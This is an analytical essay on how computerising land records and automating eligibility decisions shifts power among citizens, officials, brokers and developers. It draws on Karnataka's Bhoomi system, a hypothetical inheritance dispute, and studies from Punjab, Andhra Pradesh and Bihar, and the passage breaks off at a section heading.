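# Who gains when state records and decisions are automated

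## What state records do and who has to deal with them

Governments keep lists of who owns which plot of land, who lives at which address and who qualifies for a pension. When these lists were on paper, anyone who wanted to add or correct an entry had to go to the official who kept the book. Since the 1990s governments have moved many of the lists onto computers, and some now let software make decisions that officials used to make. They usually promise faster service and less corruption. Whether or not they deliver, automating a record or a decision may give more power over the outcome to the citizen, the official, the go-between who used to carry the papers, or somebody who was already good at dealing with offices.

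Land records are a good case for studying automation, especially in Karnataka. It was the first Indian state to computerise its land records, and it has since automated them in several quite different ways.

### What a registry settles

A registry is an official list that settles a legal fact, such as who owns a plot or who is a resident. Deininger, Hilhorst and colleagues (2025), in *Capitalizing on Digital Transformation to Enhance the Effectiveness of Property Institutions*, call property registries a pillar of state capacity and a basis for private market activity. A buyer or a bank can check the list instead of investigating the seller.

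An office can hold a great deal of information that has no legal force. In Karnataka, anyone can download a village map, but the copy has no legal validity. For 25 rupees, anyone can also download a legally valid, certified copy of the record of rights, which lists each farm plot's owners and their shares, mortgages and crops. The Indian Institute for Human Settlements (IIHS), a research and teaching body, describes both documents in its draft *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records* (2025).

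Records also vary in legal force, so "settles" can overstate what they do. Under the Karnataka Land Revenue Act of 1964, an entry in the record is presumed true until someone proves otherwise, so the burden falls on whoever disputes it. In a May 2026 judgment reprinted in Law Web's *Revenue Record Doesn't Confer Title* (2026), the Supreme Court of India summarised its precedents on whether such entries prove ownership. Land records exist for tax purposes and can support a presumption about who possesses the land, but they do not confer title. The claimants sought 600 acres on the basis of old revenue entries but had no original grant, and the court held that they had failed to prove their claim.

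Land records matter a lot in practice because other offices treat them as correct. When someone in Karnataka sells farmland, the registration software takes the seller's name from the land record, and nobody can type in a different one. An heir therefore cannot sell land that is still recorded in a dead father's name.

Eligibility decisions work in the same way. An official or a program compares the conditions in a rule with the facts about a person, usually taking those facts from a record without checking them in person. During a drought, Karnataka's government paid compensation directly into farmers' bank accounts based on a state database of farmers. Many had entered too small a plot when they signed up. The revenue minister, Krishna Byre Gowda, warned that they could lose money and gave them 15 days to correct the figure, Deccan Herald reported. An old entry could have reduced their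 compensation without any official deciding to refuse them.

### Four kinds of automation

People use "digitisation" for at least four changes, and evidence about one of them tells us little about the others.

The mildest change is scanning old records. Karnataka's record rooms are doing this now, and government staff can search the scans by keyword; public access is to come later. Scanning doesn't change the legal rules, but it affects who can find a document and how easily someone can tamper with one. The state government cited many cases of fraud by tampering with originals among its reasons for digitising when it introduced *The Karnataka Land Revenue (Amendment) Bill, 2025* (2025).

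A second change is to make the digital copy the only valid one. Karnataka stopped keeping handwritten records in 2002, and since then officials can alter an entry only through Bhoomi, the state's land record software. This limits who can alter a record, but the procedure around it may stay as it was: according to GIM International's *Bhoomi*, an early account of the system, almost every step of a mutation remained manual. (A mutation is the official change of a land record after a sale, gift or inheritance.)

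Governments can also move applications online, so that citizens type what a clerk used to write, though an official may still make the decision. Karnataka accepts mutation requests both online and at local offices. In November 2026, Manjula (2026) reported in the newspaper *Kannada Prabha* that heirs who live in other states or abroad can now submit their inheritance papers online too.

Finally, a government can let software check that certain conditions hold and change the record without an official's approval. Karnataka began doing this in April 2024 for changes that need no public notice, such as mortgages and court orders. In February 2026 it extended the method to sales and inheritances, and the minister expected it to cover nearly 98% of transfers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Karnataka Launches Automated Mutation System* (2026). The state had abandoned handwritten records more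 than twenty years earlier, so a study of "computerised land records" in Karnataka could be about records kept on computers or decisions made by software, depending on its date.

### Three heirs and one plot

Suppose a farmer called Basappa dies and leaves four acres to his three children in equal shares. Mahesh farms the land, Savita married and lives in another district, and Ravi works in Dubai. All three names need to replace their father's in the land record.

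Officially, Mahesh starts by going to the village accountant, who keeps the village's land books, to report the inheritance. The 1964 Act gives heirs three months to do this and sets a penalty of a few rupees for lateness. Mahesh has to establish who the heirs are, usually with a family tree, which is a statement of the dead person's relatives. Deccan Herald reported that the minister has told officials to work from family trees when they make inheritance entries. The accountant then writes the change into a register and gives Mahesh a counterfoil.

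The accountant is a gatekeeper, an official with discretion over whether a person gets a record or service. He can write the entry that afternoon or delay it until Mahesh offers him a bribe. He can also ask why Mahesh's sister is missing from the family tree.

The next step is the notice. Under the Government of Karnataka's *Karnataka Land Record Of Rights Rules, 1961* (1961), the accountant displayed the entry in the village office for a month and served notices on the parties. The 1964 Act entitles anyone whom the land records show to have an interest to a written notice, along with anyone else whom the officer has reason to believe has one. The records name only Basappa from the family, so Savita's notice depends on whether the accountant knows about her and admits it. In a small village he probably does know about her.

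Under the 1961 rules she had thirty days to object, and a sub-district official would then hear the dispute in public. If nobody objected, a revenue inspector, the second gatekeeper, certified the entry and it entered the record of rights. Suppose Mahesh left his sister off the family tree and she did not find out in time to object. The record would then show two owners, and the law would presume it is right. She could appeal within sixty days of learning about the entry. She could not sue the state over it, though she could ask a civil court to declare her right against her brothers.

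Such disputes can last many years. In *Jitendra Singh versus The State of Madhya Pradesh* (2021), a Supreme Court of India case, a man applied eighteen days before his grandmother died to have her land put in his name under an alleged will. A local official approved the change a month after her death, based only on that will. Her daughters and other heirs appealed. One authority reversed the decision, the next restored it, and the High Court reversed it again. Ten years after the original order, the Supreme Court upheld the High Court and told the grandson to prove his will in a civil court. In a case before the Karnataka High Court in 2026, a widow was still contesting an entry from 1994. She said her husband's relatives had obtained it without any notice to him.

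The paper procedure gave heirs like Savita a human check that often failed. In its May 2026 summary, the Supreme Court said it is "not uncommon" for the village record keeper to tinker with the entries.

Now the same death after February 2026. Mahesh applies through the state's website. If he dislikes forms he pays a kiosk operator to do it, who is then acting as a broker, meaning anyone outside the agency who deals with it for others for a fee or a favour. Ravi sends his papers from Dubai. The notice period for an inheritance is 15 days, and if nobody objects the software changes the record on the sixteenth. No revenue inspector approves it. (The IIHS draft, which predates this system, is inconsistent about inheritance. It places it both among the changes with a 15-day notice and among those with none, and with no notice Savita would have no chance to object at all.)

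Savita's chances depend on whether she hears about the application in time. The system sends text messages to the parties, but one can reach her only if somebody has supplied her number, and Mahesh is the person filling in the application. A village official also puts up a paper notice, but she no longer lives in the village. IIHS found no way to object online, so even if a cousin tells her, she has to travel to a government office, while her brother can apply from home.

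Officials have less discretion in this procedure than they used to, partly because whoever designed the form now decides what heirs must produce besides the family tree. The official who issues or accepts the family tree still decides, in effect, who the heirs are. In a case before the Karnataka High Court in 2025, the applicants had a court decree recording a settlement about their land. The head of the sub-district office told them to come back with a surveyor's sketch, because the registration portal allowed the change only with one. He may have thought the requirement silly, but he had little power to waive it.

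Mahesh gains from the online version whether or not he is honest. Savita's loss is harder to determine, because the inspector might have noticed her absence or might have taken Mahesh's money to overlook it.

Many people are in roughly her position. While linking land records to identity numbers, Karnataka's village officers found that about 4.8 million of about 41 million owners on record were dead. The minister has also complained that relatives deny women their share of land, according to Deccan Herald's *Kin denying women land share* (2026). Buyers have an easier time. A death triggers no automatic message to the land record office, but when someone registers a sale of farmland, the registration office's computer notifies that office and the mutation begins without an application from the buyer.

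### What it costs to deal with an office

Some families leave a dead man's name on the record because they are content with an informal division of the land. Others leave it there at least partly because of the trouble of changing it. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) gives the standard account of that trouble. It divides administrative burden, the trouble a person has in dealing with the state, into three parts, which it calls costs.

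- Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service or procedure exists, whether one qualifies and how to use it. Savita has to discover that a mutation is pending, and within 15 days.
- Compliance costs are the forms, the documents, the journeys and the responses to whatever officials demand. For her this means a trip to a government office with proof that she is Basappa's daughter.
- Psychological costs are the stigma, the stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. She will have to accuse her brother in front of an official.

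Moynihan and his co-authors draw their evidence from American social programmes, where the effects are easiest to count. Take-up, the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it, is close to 100% for universal programmes such as Social Security. In the estimates they collected, it was about two-thirds for food stamps and between 30% and 60% for unemployment insurance. They trace the gap to the need to sort eligible from ineligible people, which means more paperwork for everyone who applies. Information alone can make a large difference. When the tax authority sent reminders to people who seemed to qualify for a tax credit for low earners, take-up rose by 41% among those who had not claimed at first, although the reminders did not change anyone's entitlement.

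Burdens can also serve a purpose, as Moynihan and colleagues argue. The 15-day wait is a burden on Mahesh, but it is the only protection Savita has. Abolishing it would speed up every honest inheritance in the state and make dishonest ones much easier to get away with.

The state can carry the burden instead of the citizen, and how much of it the state takes on is, in their view, often a political choice. In one Karnataka district, officials have gone door to door to trace the heirs of dead landowners and update the records free of charge, Deccan Herald reported. A similar campaign in Bastar, a district in the state of Chhattisgarh, settled 8,241 inheritance cases, which gave the heirs access to welfare schemes and credit, according to Oneindia's *Bastar District Lands Mutation Campaign Resolved 8,241 Heirs* (2026). The heirs' legal rights stayed the same, but officials did work that the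 heirs would otherwise have had to do.

The same procedure is harder for some people than for others. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, call administrative burdens both a source and a consequence of inequality. The ability to navigate is the time, literacy, money, documents and contacts that a person can use to move a claim through an agency. Mahesh has plenty of it for this plot because he lives nearby, holds the family papers and knows the accountant. Savita could have less of it even if she were better educated than he is.

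From here on, leverage means being able to obtain, block, correct or speed up an official outcome. A system that improves one of these abilities may not improve the others. Online applications helped Mahesh obtain the change he wanted and get it sooner. Savita needed to block that change or, failing that, correct it afterwards, and the new system did little to help her. A study that measured only how fast applications went through would count the system as a success.

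Researchers and officials disagree about who gains power when state records and decisions are automated. Some hold that digital records shift power from gatekeepers to ordinary citizens. Others hold that it goes mostly to people and firms who could already work the system. A third view is that it depends on whether people still have to apply at all. More recently, they have disagreed about whether AI that can search, write and file on someone's behalf will narrow or widen the gap in people's ability to deal with the state.

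## The case that digital records weaken gatekeepers

Reformers start from the village accountant's control over land records. He kept the only copy and chose when to open it. A farmer who needed a certified copy for a crop loan could not get one elsewhere, check what it recorded about his land, or prove that the accountant was stalling and not just busy. An official in that position can charge people for access to their own records. Reformers would take away his control over both access and timing. If anyone can read the record, he cannot charge for the information, and if software sets the order and deadline for requests, he cannot charge to speed them up.

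Rajeev Chawla, Karnataka's secretary for e-governance, made this argument in his chapter on Bhoomi in *e-Governance: Case Studies*. Under the old system, he wrote, getting a copy of a land record took 3 to 30 days, depending on how much the farmer needed it and how large a bribe he paid. The usual bribe was 100 to 2,000 rupees, roughly $2 to $43 at the time, and a deliberately ambiguous entry could cost 10,000. Some landowners paid accountants to put poor farmers' land in the landowners' names. Rich farmers could also buy false crop records to inflate their insurance claims, which would raise premiums for everyone else. On this account, the poor should gain most from open records because they lose most under a closed system, where richer neighbours can always outbid them.

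In the Pakistani province of Punjab, the official who keeps the land records is the patwari. In the World Bank's *In Pakistan and Beyond, Land Records Get a Digital Upgrade* (2017), a farmer, Shahnaz Bibi, describes a two-year struggle to get title to a small plot from patwaris who asked for bribes. The bank helped pay for Punjab's reform, so it had a reason to choose her story, but her experience was common. *Digitization and Development* (Beg 2021) cites a Gallup survey in which 82% of farm households said they had paid a bribe for a land record service at some point.

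### Bhoomi

Karnataka had been trying to computerise its land records since 1991, but for years the plans left out the sub-district offices where staff changed the records. The state then ordered every sub-district to finish computerising by March 2002. About 9,000 village accountants, each covering three or four villages, held some 20 million records for 6.7 million farmers. Operators typed these into a database, and the accountants compared every printout with their registers before signing it. More senior officials checked samples, from 30% for revenue inspectors down to 1% for the head of the district. The database therefore began as a copy of the accountants' registers, including their mistakes.

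A farmer could now go to a kiosk at the sub-district office, give a name or plot number, and pay 15 rupees for a printed copy. A second screen let the customer watch what the clerk was doing. Anyone could ask for the record of any plot. Officials logged in with a thumbprint and the system recorded their changes, so a supervisor could trace each one to a person.

The software numbered every mutation request, and officials had to take them in order. An official who set one aside had to record a reason. If the revenue inspector had not acted within 50 days, the applicant could go to another officer.

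The Public Affairs Council, an independent body in Bangalore, surveyed users in July 2002. These are some of the results that Chawla reports:

| | Village accountant | Bhoomi kiosk |
|---|---|---|
| Got the record in one visit | 5% | 72% |
| Waited ten minutes or less | 27% | 79% |
| Managed without help | 25% | 66% |
| Received a document with no errors | 63% | 74% |
| Paid a bribe | about 66% | 3% |

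He estimated that the average bribe fell from 152 rupees to 3. Even after paying the 15-rupee fee, a farmer was about 134 rupees better off.

These differences are probably too large to be explained by faulty memories of the old system alone. But Chawla gives percentages without the number of people interviewed, and he does not separate rich users from poor ones. Two-thirds of kiosk users also said they got no receipt for the 15 rupees they paid, even though the project was about accountability.

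A bigger limitation is that the survey covered only copies of records. Printing a copy takes no judgement, so it was the easiest part of the accountant's power to remove. Changing a record is worth more to everyone involved, and Chawla concedes that officers kept "a large amount of discretion" over changes. The village accountant still delivered the notices and the revenue inspector still passed the order. Requests for changes, known as mutations, rose by 85%, to nearly a million a year. Chawla reads this as approval of the new system, though a busier land market would have had the same effect. In interviews at one centre in January 2001, 20 of 23 users preferred the old system, mainly because of power cuts. Researchers who later did fieldwork around Bangalore reached much harsher conclusions about who benefited.

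### Karnataka two decades on

The state has since removed much more discretion, at least over timing. The IIHS draft, *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records*, gives average times from the state's own monitoring office. In 2023 a mutation with a 7-day notice took 13 days and one with a 15-day notice took 32. From January 2024 the averages were 9.4 and 17.5 days. Officials now add only about two and a half days to the notice period the law requires, so they have very little delay left that they could charge people to shorten. Mutations that need no notice take less than a day on average, and they made up 1.8 million of the 2.5 million mutations in the 2023–24 financial year.

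It is less clear how much of this happens without an official. Sukumaran (2025), in *The Ground Reality*, a report for the magazine *India Today*, reports that 67% of updates involve no manual intervention. The IIHS draft also says that mutations without notice need no manual step, but its description of the workflow has a revenue inspector approving them. In 2024, at least, "automatic" may have meant that the inspector approved whatever the software sent him.

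People can get the records faster, but their content has improved less. IIHS researchers looked at 100 plots in two villages chosen with the revenue department's help. A quarter of the owners reported an error. In 11% of cases the error concerned ownership, such as an inheritance nobody had entered or a name that did not belong, and the rest were smaller matters such as misspellings. Another 11% of owners had a bank loan that the record did not show.

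As with objections, owners have to ask for corrections in person, and some hinted that officials across the departments expected payments, which discouraged them from applying. One hundred plots cannot represent a whole state, but the pattern fits the reformers' theory. Officials lost the power to charge for copies, where the state removed both secrecy and discretion. They seem to have kept some of that power over corrections, where an official still has to agree that the book is wrong.

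### Registries in Andhra Pradesh and Punjab

User surveys cannot show whether a new system changed anything beyond people's dealings with the office. To measure wider effects, economists have mostly compared places that got a system at different times, since governments rarely introduce one everywhere at once. If lending rises in each district soon after its registry goes digital, but not in districts still waiting, the digital registry is the likely reason.

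Deininger and Goyal (2010), in *Going digital*, used this method in Andhra Pradesh, east of Karnataka. Andhra Pradesh computerised its 387 registry offices in stages between 1999 and 2005, and they compared the dates with quarterly commercial bank lending in each area. In the World Bank's *Benefits of Land Registry Digitization*, Goyal reports that credit rose by an average of 10.5% in fully urban areas, with an increase of about 3% in the first year and 15% from the third year on. Credit did not rise in purely rural areas.

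Goyal argues that the reform worked by letting banks look up a property's past transactions and existing debts online. In towns the registry was the only written evidence of ownership. In the countryside, opening the registry to the public did little because people relied on village land records instead, which the state had computerised but failed to keep up to date or link to the registry.

Town dwellers with property to pledge gained, and presumably so did their banks. Registered mortgages eventually rose by 32%, more than credit did, so some of the borrowers may have been new. The data do not show whether any new borrowers were poor. Deininger and Goyal also found that a cut in stamp duty, a tax on property transactions, had much larger effects than computerisation, and they expected the impact of computerisation to stay marginal without deeper changes to property rights.

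Punjab's reform was more ambitious and reached the countryside. About 8,000 patwaris had kept the records of 20 million landowners, sometimes in cloth bags. Between 2011 and 2015 the province opened 150 service centres, one per sub-district, which took over the records and processed changes to them. The average time for a transaction fell from two months to 45 minutes. Beg compared districts that got their centres earlier with those that got them later, using five rounds of a household survey.

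She found no change in who owned land or how often people sold it, but landowning households became 6 percentage points more likely to rent out land, from a base of 22%, and 12% less likely to farm at all. She argues that owners had been farming land themselves because they feared losing it, and that a secure record let them rent it out and take up other work. Households that kept farming rented more land, and the average farm grew by about an acre, or 15%.

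Beg's results also come closest to supporting the reformers' view of who gains. The effects were largest for the poorest quarter of landowning households and significantly smaller for the richest. Landless farmers gained slightly more rented land than farmers who owned land.

Aman-Rana and Minaudier (2024) studied the same reform from the officials' side in *Spillovers in State Capacity Building*. The share of officials who agreed that citizens paid bribes for land titles fell from 48% to 33%. But the officials who had kept the land records also collected a tax on farming, and after digitisation the tax they collected fell by 84% compared with districts still waiting for the new system. Harvests did not shrink, judging by satellite images, and farm profits rose.

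Aman-Rana and Minaudier suggest that collectors used to process a farmer's land papers, or help with a land dispute, in return for payment of his tax. Once they lost control of the records, they had nothing to bargain with. This is good evidence that the reform took power away from gatekeepers, because the state lost revenue and had no reason to want that. Landowners who owed the tax gained. Some may have gained dishonestly, since officials also began to report less cultivated land, which would make sense if they were now taking bribes for low tax assessments instead of for titles. Digital systems do not always hurt tax collection. Aman-Rana and Minaudier cite studies that found benefits, including Okunogbe and Pouliquen's work on electronic tax filing.

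In Pakistan's Punjab province, brothers could easily leave their sisters out of an inheritance by influencing the local officer. The new system required biometric verification to record an inheritance. According to the International Growth Centre's *Strengthening women's property rights in Pakistan brings opportunities*, women whose fathers died after the reform were 8.7 percentage points more likely to have inherited land and kept it, from a base of 12.9%.

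Some families seem to have looked for other ways to deny daughters their share. Women who turned 18 after the reform were less likely to hold a national identity card, and a daughter who is missing from the identity database can still lose her share. Daughters in landowning families also attended school less. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

### Two experiments on the same wage scheme

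India's rural employment scheme promises every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Local officials have stolen from it mainly by inventing workers, known as ghosts, and by claiming wages in the names of real people who got neither the work nor the money. Two state governments each tried to stop this with a different technology, and both let researchers choose at random which places got it first.

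Andhra Pradesh used smartcards that held workers' fingerprints. Before, many workers handed their papers to a local official, who collected their wages in bulk and brought back the cash. With the cards, a bank's agent paid workers in the village after checking their fingerprints against the card. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, compared 112 sub-districts that got the cards early with 45 that got them later. About 19 million people lived in the trial area.

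After two years, households in the early group earned 24% more from the scheme, while the government spent no more than before. Workers collected their pay 6 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. The share of households with any work under the scheme rose from 42% to 49%, apparently because officials who could no longer claim wages for idle people gave them real work. The researchers estimate that the share of funds lost between government and worker fell from 31% to 18%. The rise in workers' earnings is more certain than this estimate, which has a wide margin of error because many households held several job cards.

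Workers gained at the expense of corrupt officials. Muralidharan and colleagues also checked whether some households lost despite the average gain. They ranked households in both groups from worst to best on each outcome that had improved, and at every rank the smartcard group did at least as well as the other group. This is reassuring about the poor as a group, but some individuals may still have lost.

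The state also made people less likely to lose out by choosing to keep paying those without cards. After two years, only about half of payments went to people with cards. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a fingerprint is the only way to get paid. Jharkhand, another Indian state, later made fingerprint checks compulsory for food rations.

Bihar changed an earlier step, in which village councils drew money from the state. A council used to receive an advance, spend it, and ask two higher levels of officials for more, without listing whom it had paid. Refilling an account took three months on average. The state had already told districts to top up accounts whenever the balance fell below 100,000 rupees, but district officials ignored the instruction and kept bargaining. The state then removed them from the process. Under the new system, a council entered the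 names of its workers and what it owed them, and the software released the money without anyone's approval.

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, evaluated the change across 195 sub-districts with 33 million people. Spending fell by 24%. Households surveyed separately reported no less work and no lower wages, so most of the saving must have been money that never reached workers. They also matched six million names on the scheme's lists against a census and found fewer invented households where the new system ran. The median wealth declared by the scheme's officials was 14% lower.

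Santhosh Mathew, a co-author, had helped design the reform as a senior official in Bihar. His involvement is a reason for some caution, but evidence from several independent sources points the same way.

However, the saving in Bihar went to the government, not to workers, whose pay arrived later than before. The officials who had lost out lobbied hard against the experiment, and the state stopped it after seven months. At the time the only visible figures were a fall in spending and a rise in delays, so the officials could argue that the new rules were destroying the scheme. India later introduced a similar system nationally. Spending on wages fell by 19% and stayed down for years, which is evidence against the common worry that officials soon get around any new control.

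Both reforms reduced theft from the same scheme. In Andhra Pradesh, the technology controlled the last step, where workers received their cash, so workers kept the money officials had been taking. Bihar's system controlled how much the council could draw, so the money stayed in the treasury.

### What the case needs to be true

There is strong evidence that digital systems reduce bribery and theft. Reformers also argue that these systems weaken gatekeepers' power, but this argument holds only if poorer users gain at least as much as everyone else and nobody else can take over the gatekeeper's role.

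Even without bribes, people still spend time and money getting records. Chawla reports the complaint of a farmer in Bijapur district who paid 10 rupees for the bus and 15 for the record, and sometimes spent two days getting it because the queue was so long. He had preferred the village accountant. Replacing 9,000 local sources of records with 177 kiosks could easily have meant more travel and longer queues.

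Beg points out that people in Punjab already had to travel to district offices at several stages of a land transaction, so a single centre could save them journeys. In Andhra Pradesh, agents paid people in their own villages, and Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the faster payments to this reorganisation rather than to the fingerprints. Where services are provided may matter more to the poor than the software used.

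All these systems put a new gatekeeper between the citizen and the state. In Bihar most council officials lacked the equipment or skill to enter workers' names, so they took their lists to the sub-district office, where a data entry operator helped them. Nobody got paid until the names were entered. An operator who could delay a list could delay payment, and so had some of the power that the district official lost.

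Competition can limit that power. Karnataka lets private shops issue certified copies of land records for a fee, so a farmer who dislikes one shop can try another. Andhra Pradesh instead gave each district to a single bank and required the bank's contractors to hire women who lived in the village, had finished secondary school and were not related to village officials. The contractors often struggled to find anyone who met every condition. Local officials tried to influence who got the job, presumably because they expected it to carry some power.

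## The case that digital records strengthen those already able to use them

Critics of Bhoomi mostly agree with the reformers that it weakened the village accountant, but they argue that much of his power went to senior officials and property developers, who had the money, lawyers and contacts to use the new records. Poorer owners lost a local official they knew how to deal with.

Goutham Venki's experience supports both sides of the argument. *Indian land program shows tech's limits* (Nessman, 2012), an Associated Press report, describes how a powerful landlord had taken land from Venki's great-grandfather. In 2004 Venki and about a dozen others from his community of migrant stoneworkers looked up the land at a Bhoomi office and found that the landlord had just sold it to a developer. Venki sued and won. He then borrowed 120,000 rupees (more than $2,000) at 60% interest to bribe officials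 to put the land back in his name. A month later the developer appealed.

### One valid record

A family in Karnataka could support its claim to a plot by registering a deed, getting an entry in the revenue records or the village council's property book, or writing an agreement on stamped paper with council members as witnesses. Benjamin and Raman (2011) argue in *Illegible Claims, Legal Titles, and the Worlding of Bangalore* that digital titling reduced these options to one. According to an LSE blog's summary of their work, only the digital record counted as legal title after Bhoomi, the state's program to digitize land records, and very small farmers were among those who lost.

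Bhoomi, Karnataka's digital land records system, changed practice more than law. The state kept its system of deeds, and PRS Legislative Research's *Land Records and Titles in India* describes land ownership as still presumptive, meaning open to challenge. But because the registration software takes the seller's name from Bhoomi, someone who holds farmland under a stamped-paper agreement has to get the record changed before selling.

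Bhoomi also preserved whatever the old books contained. Yashoda Puttappa, a land rights activist, told Nessman that a wealthy upper-caste neighbour took four acres from her grandfather in the 1940s as supposed repayment of a loan. The database now lists the land under that man's name. She thought Bhoomi made new forgeries harder but also made old land grabs more respectable. Chawla, who created the system, said he had known the records were "garbage" but that cleaning them first would have taken too long. He expected the errors to disappear as people sold land, which could take another 30 years. Copying the records uncorrected was probably the only way to get the system running, but it left people like Puttappa to prove their case against an official database.

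Copying the paper records added new mistakes. *Computerisation of Land Records in Karnataka*, a report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, the national auditor, for the year to March 2007, lists 289,489 requests for corrections in seven districts in the first year. If those districts held an average share of the state's 20 million records, that is about one request for every 18 records. The software marked land as private unless the operator chose otherwise, and in three offices the auditors found 1,623 plots of government land marked private. The state replied that many errors came from the paper originals and that the private label did not affect anyone's title.

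The database had no category for some kinds of claim. Karnataka's records once contained more than 1,500 types of tenure, meaning ways of holding land, and Bhoomi reduced them to 256. At a World Bank conference in 2004, Bhoomi's chief architect gave this reduction as a reason for the system's success. Benjamin and Raman consider it a loss because, they say, it merged various kinds of common, customary and granted land into a single category of public land. The state used to grant such land to poorer groups, among others, but had increasingly been acquiring it for technology parks and expensive housing.

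It is hard to know how many real rights disappeared. Karnataka was formed in 1956 from regions with different land systems, and *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records* notes that computerisation standardised their terms and land categories. Some of the 1,500 types were probably different names for the same thing. The limit of 256 may have come from the software's design, since one byte can hold 256 different codes.

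The general theory behind this objection comes from the political scientist James Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argued that governments make societies "legible" by replacing local arrangements that only insiders understand with standard categories that an official can read from far away. A standard land record helps tax collectors and buyers who have never seen the village, but the cultivators may find the new system harder to understand than the old one.

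Benjamin and Raman go further and argue that unclear records can protect poorer people. Much of Bangalore's economy consists of small firms making silk, clothing and machine parts, often in unplanned settlements with unclear titles. A company that wants forty adjoining plots for a shopping mall will struggle if it can't tell who owns them.

But unclear records protected landlords too. Puttappa described wealthy families who tricked illiterate borrowers into putting thumbprints on sale documents. "You couldn't even fight in the courts, because you didn't have the records," she said. Without a record, whoever physically controls the land tends to keep it, whether a squatter or a landlord.

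### Decisions move away from the village

*Bhoomi: 'E-Governance', Or, An Anti-Politics Machine* (Benjamin, Bhuvaneswari and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known critical study of Bhoomi. Between 2003 and 2005 the team did fieldwork in six districts, in the villages and suburbs just outside Bangalore. They found that digitisation led to more corruption and much more bribery, and that land transactions took substantially longer. Very large players in the land market captured "vast quantities of land" during a property boom. The team blamed the transfer of records and control over them from the village to higher offices.

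Bhuvaneswari Raman, one of the team, explains the mechanism in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency* (2012). Poorer households used to get records and services through their connections with junior officials. Reformers saw those connections as corruption and set out to break them. In her view, the reform did not check senior officials, who were close to politicians and large developers. Copying the records into the database also introduced mistakes in names and areas. Owners often left these uncorrected because fixing one meant bribing senior officials and paying for repeated trips to the office.

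The Communication Initiative's *Evaluation of Computerisation of Land Records in Karnataka* summarises a study that also found changes to records had become harder in Gulbarga, a district far from Bangalore. Researchers visited all ten of the district's sub-districts in early 2002, soon after Bhoomi arrived. Corrections and changes after land sales took longer than before, and people depended more on the village accountant for them. Each entry also needed the thumbprint of the head of the sub-district office, who was often unavailable, so Bhoomi seems to have added a second official who could delay these requests.

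In *Computers and Politics* (1982), James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer studied computing in US city governments. They found that computers mostly strengthened whoever was already dominant, because those people decided which systems to buy and what information the systems would produce. They called this reinforcement politics. Some people had expected computers to give power to technical experts, and others had expected them to open government to the public.

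Bhoomi fits the pattern, since senior officials commissioned it and gained control over their juniors. The poor can also gain under this theory. If the people in charge want workers to get their full wages, as Andhra Pradesh's government apparently did with its smartcards, a computer system can help make that happen.

### Who reads an open record

Everyone has the same right to look up any plot of land, but critics say the information is most useful to those with the money to act on it.

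Raman reports that property developers were a dominant group among those consulting Bangalore's land records. They wanted to know how an owner held each plot, what the owner's circumstances were and whether there was a dispute. They used this information, along with money, physical force and news of family crises, to press people to sell. In later fieldwork, in 2010 and 2011, some people in rural districts near Bangalore said that open access to their records weakened their position against estate agents.

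Suppose Basappa dies and a developer looks up the record of his four acres. It shows a crop loan and three heirs with separate shares, so the developer can guess that Ravi, the heir in Dubai, may sell cheaply and approach him first. The heirs can't learn from the record how much the developer is willing to pay.

Raman also says that small local developers dominated Bangalore's property market until the mid-1990s, relying on their knowledge of village histories. Large firms lacked that knowledge and had trouble assembling big sites. A searchable database let them buy some of what the local firms had learned, so the losers probably included some local developers.

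She gives no count of users, and her claim about developers can't apply to the whole state. Karnataka had issued 49 million copies of computerised records by November 2006, according to Prakash and De's *Enactment of Technology Structures in ICT4D Projects* (2007), and most must have gone to farmers. Their own research, based on about 160 interviews in two districts, shows more precisely what people did with the copies.

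In Mandya, a district between Bangalore and Mysore, most cultivators own their land and have papers going back generations. Bhoomi, the computerised land record system, made it easier for them to get a document they used to obtain bank loans, buy subsidised seed and sell sugar cane to the factory. Some also used it to guarantee bail.

Koppal, in the north-east, had been an estate under a hereditary lord, and many people there still farm as tenants without a legal agreement. The record has a column for the plot's cultivator, and a tenant named there has a stronger claim to the land. Landowners therefore got a new copy at least once a year to check that it did not name a tenant. One of them, a schoolteacher with about two hectares, did not mind other mistakes in his record as long as the cultivator column showed his own name. The tenants knew about the record but had no use for it.

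By May 2006 people had used the kiosks 1.84 million times in Mandya and 0.83 million times in Koppal, or about four times per landholding in each district. Judged by visits alone, the kiosks would appear equally successful, but the records helped small farmers to borrow in one district and helped landlords to keep tenants unrecorded in the other. The Gulbarga researchers looked for cases in which computerisation had exposed a hidden tenancy and found none.

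#### The dispute at Marakkanam

Raman also studied a case that involved no land database. In Marakkanam, a small town near Chennai in Tamil Nadu, a man from the Mudaliar caste holds about three acres at the edge of a forest reserve. His caste used to control the town's land and economy. The village council's office issued his title in the 1970s, when upper castes dominated it. Dalits, members of castes that others treated as untouchable, live next to the forest. They say that the land was common forest and that he took it bit by bit.

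The Dalit group used India's Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request government documents, to ask the Forest Department for its old survey maps. Each request brought an evasive reply. Officials told the group that the department could not disprove the man's claim with the records it had. In 2006 the group's leader was attacked, allegedly by the man who held the land. The dispute was still going on when Raman published her study in 2012.

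The group's best evidence was a set of old books that the traditional village accountant had kept. Members got them through family ties and contacts in the council office. They had access to these books in earlier years but began to challenge the title only after Dalit candidates had started winning council elections. Raman concludes that information helped them because they already had local knowledge and, by then, political power.

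Reformers could reasonably argue instead that the Forest Department was withholding its maps, and that nobody would have needed to ask for them if it had published them online. Raman answers that several offices hold conflicting records of the same land, and publishing all of them would not settle which one should count. She is probably right that the maps alone would not have ended the dispute, but the group would still have been better off with them.

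The same Act has also worked against poor people. Raman describes wealthier residents who used it to obtain city plans and press officials to clear slums. Slum dwellers had often delayed evictions by quietly lobbying politicians, which is harder once the matter is on record.

Michael Gurstein, a Canadian researcher, turned these findings into a general argument in *Open Data: Empowering the Empowered or Effective Data Use for Everyone?* (2011). He wrote that to benefit from published data, people need an internet connection, equipment, skills, help in interpreting the data and some way of acting on it. Publishing data without providing those things helps people who already have them. Gurstein took one of his central examples, Bhoomi, from Benjamin and colleagues, so their study, Raman's article and Gurstein's essay rest largely on the same fieldwork.

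### Repeat players

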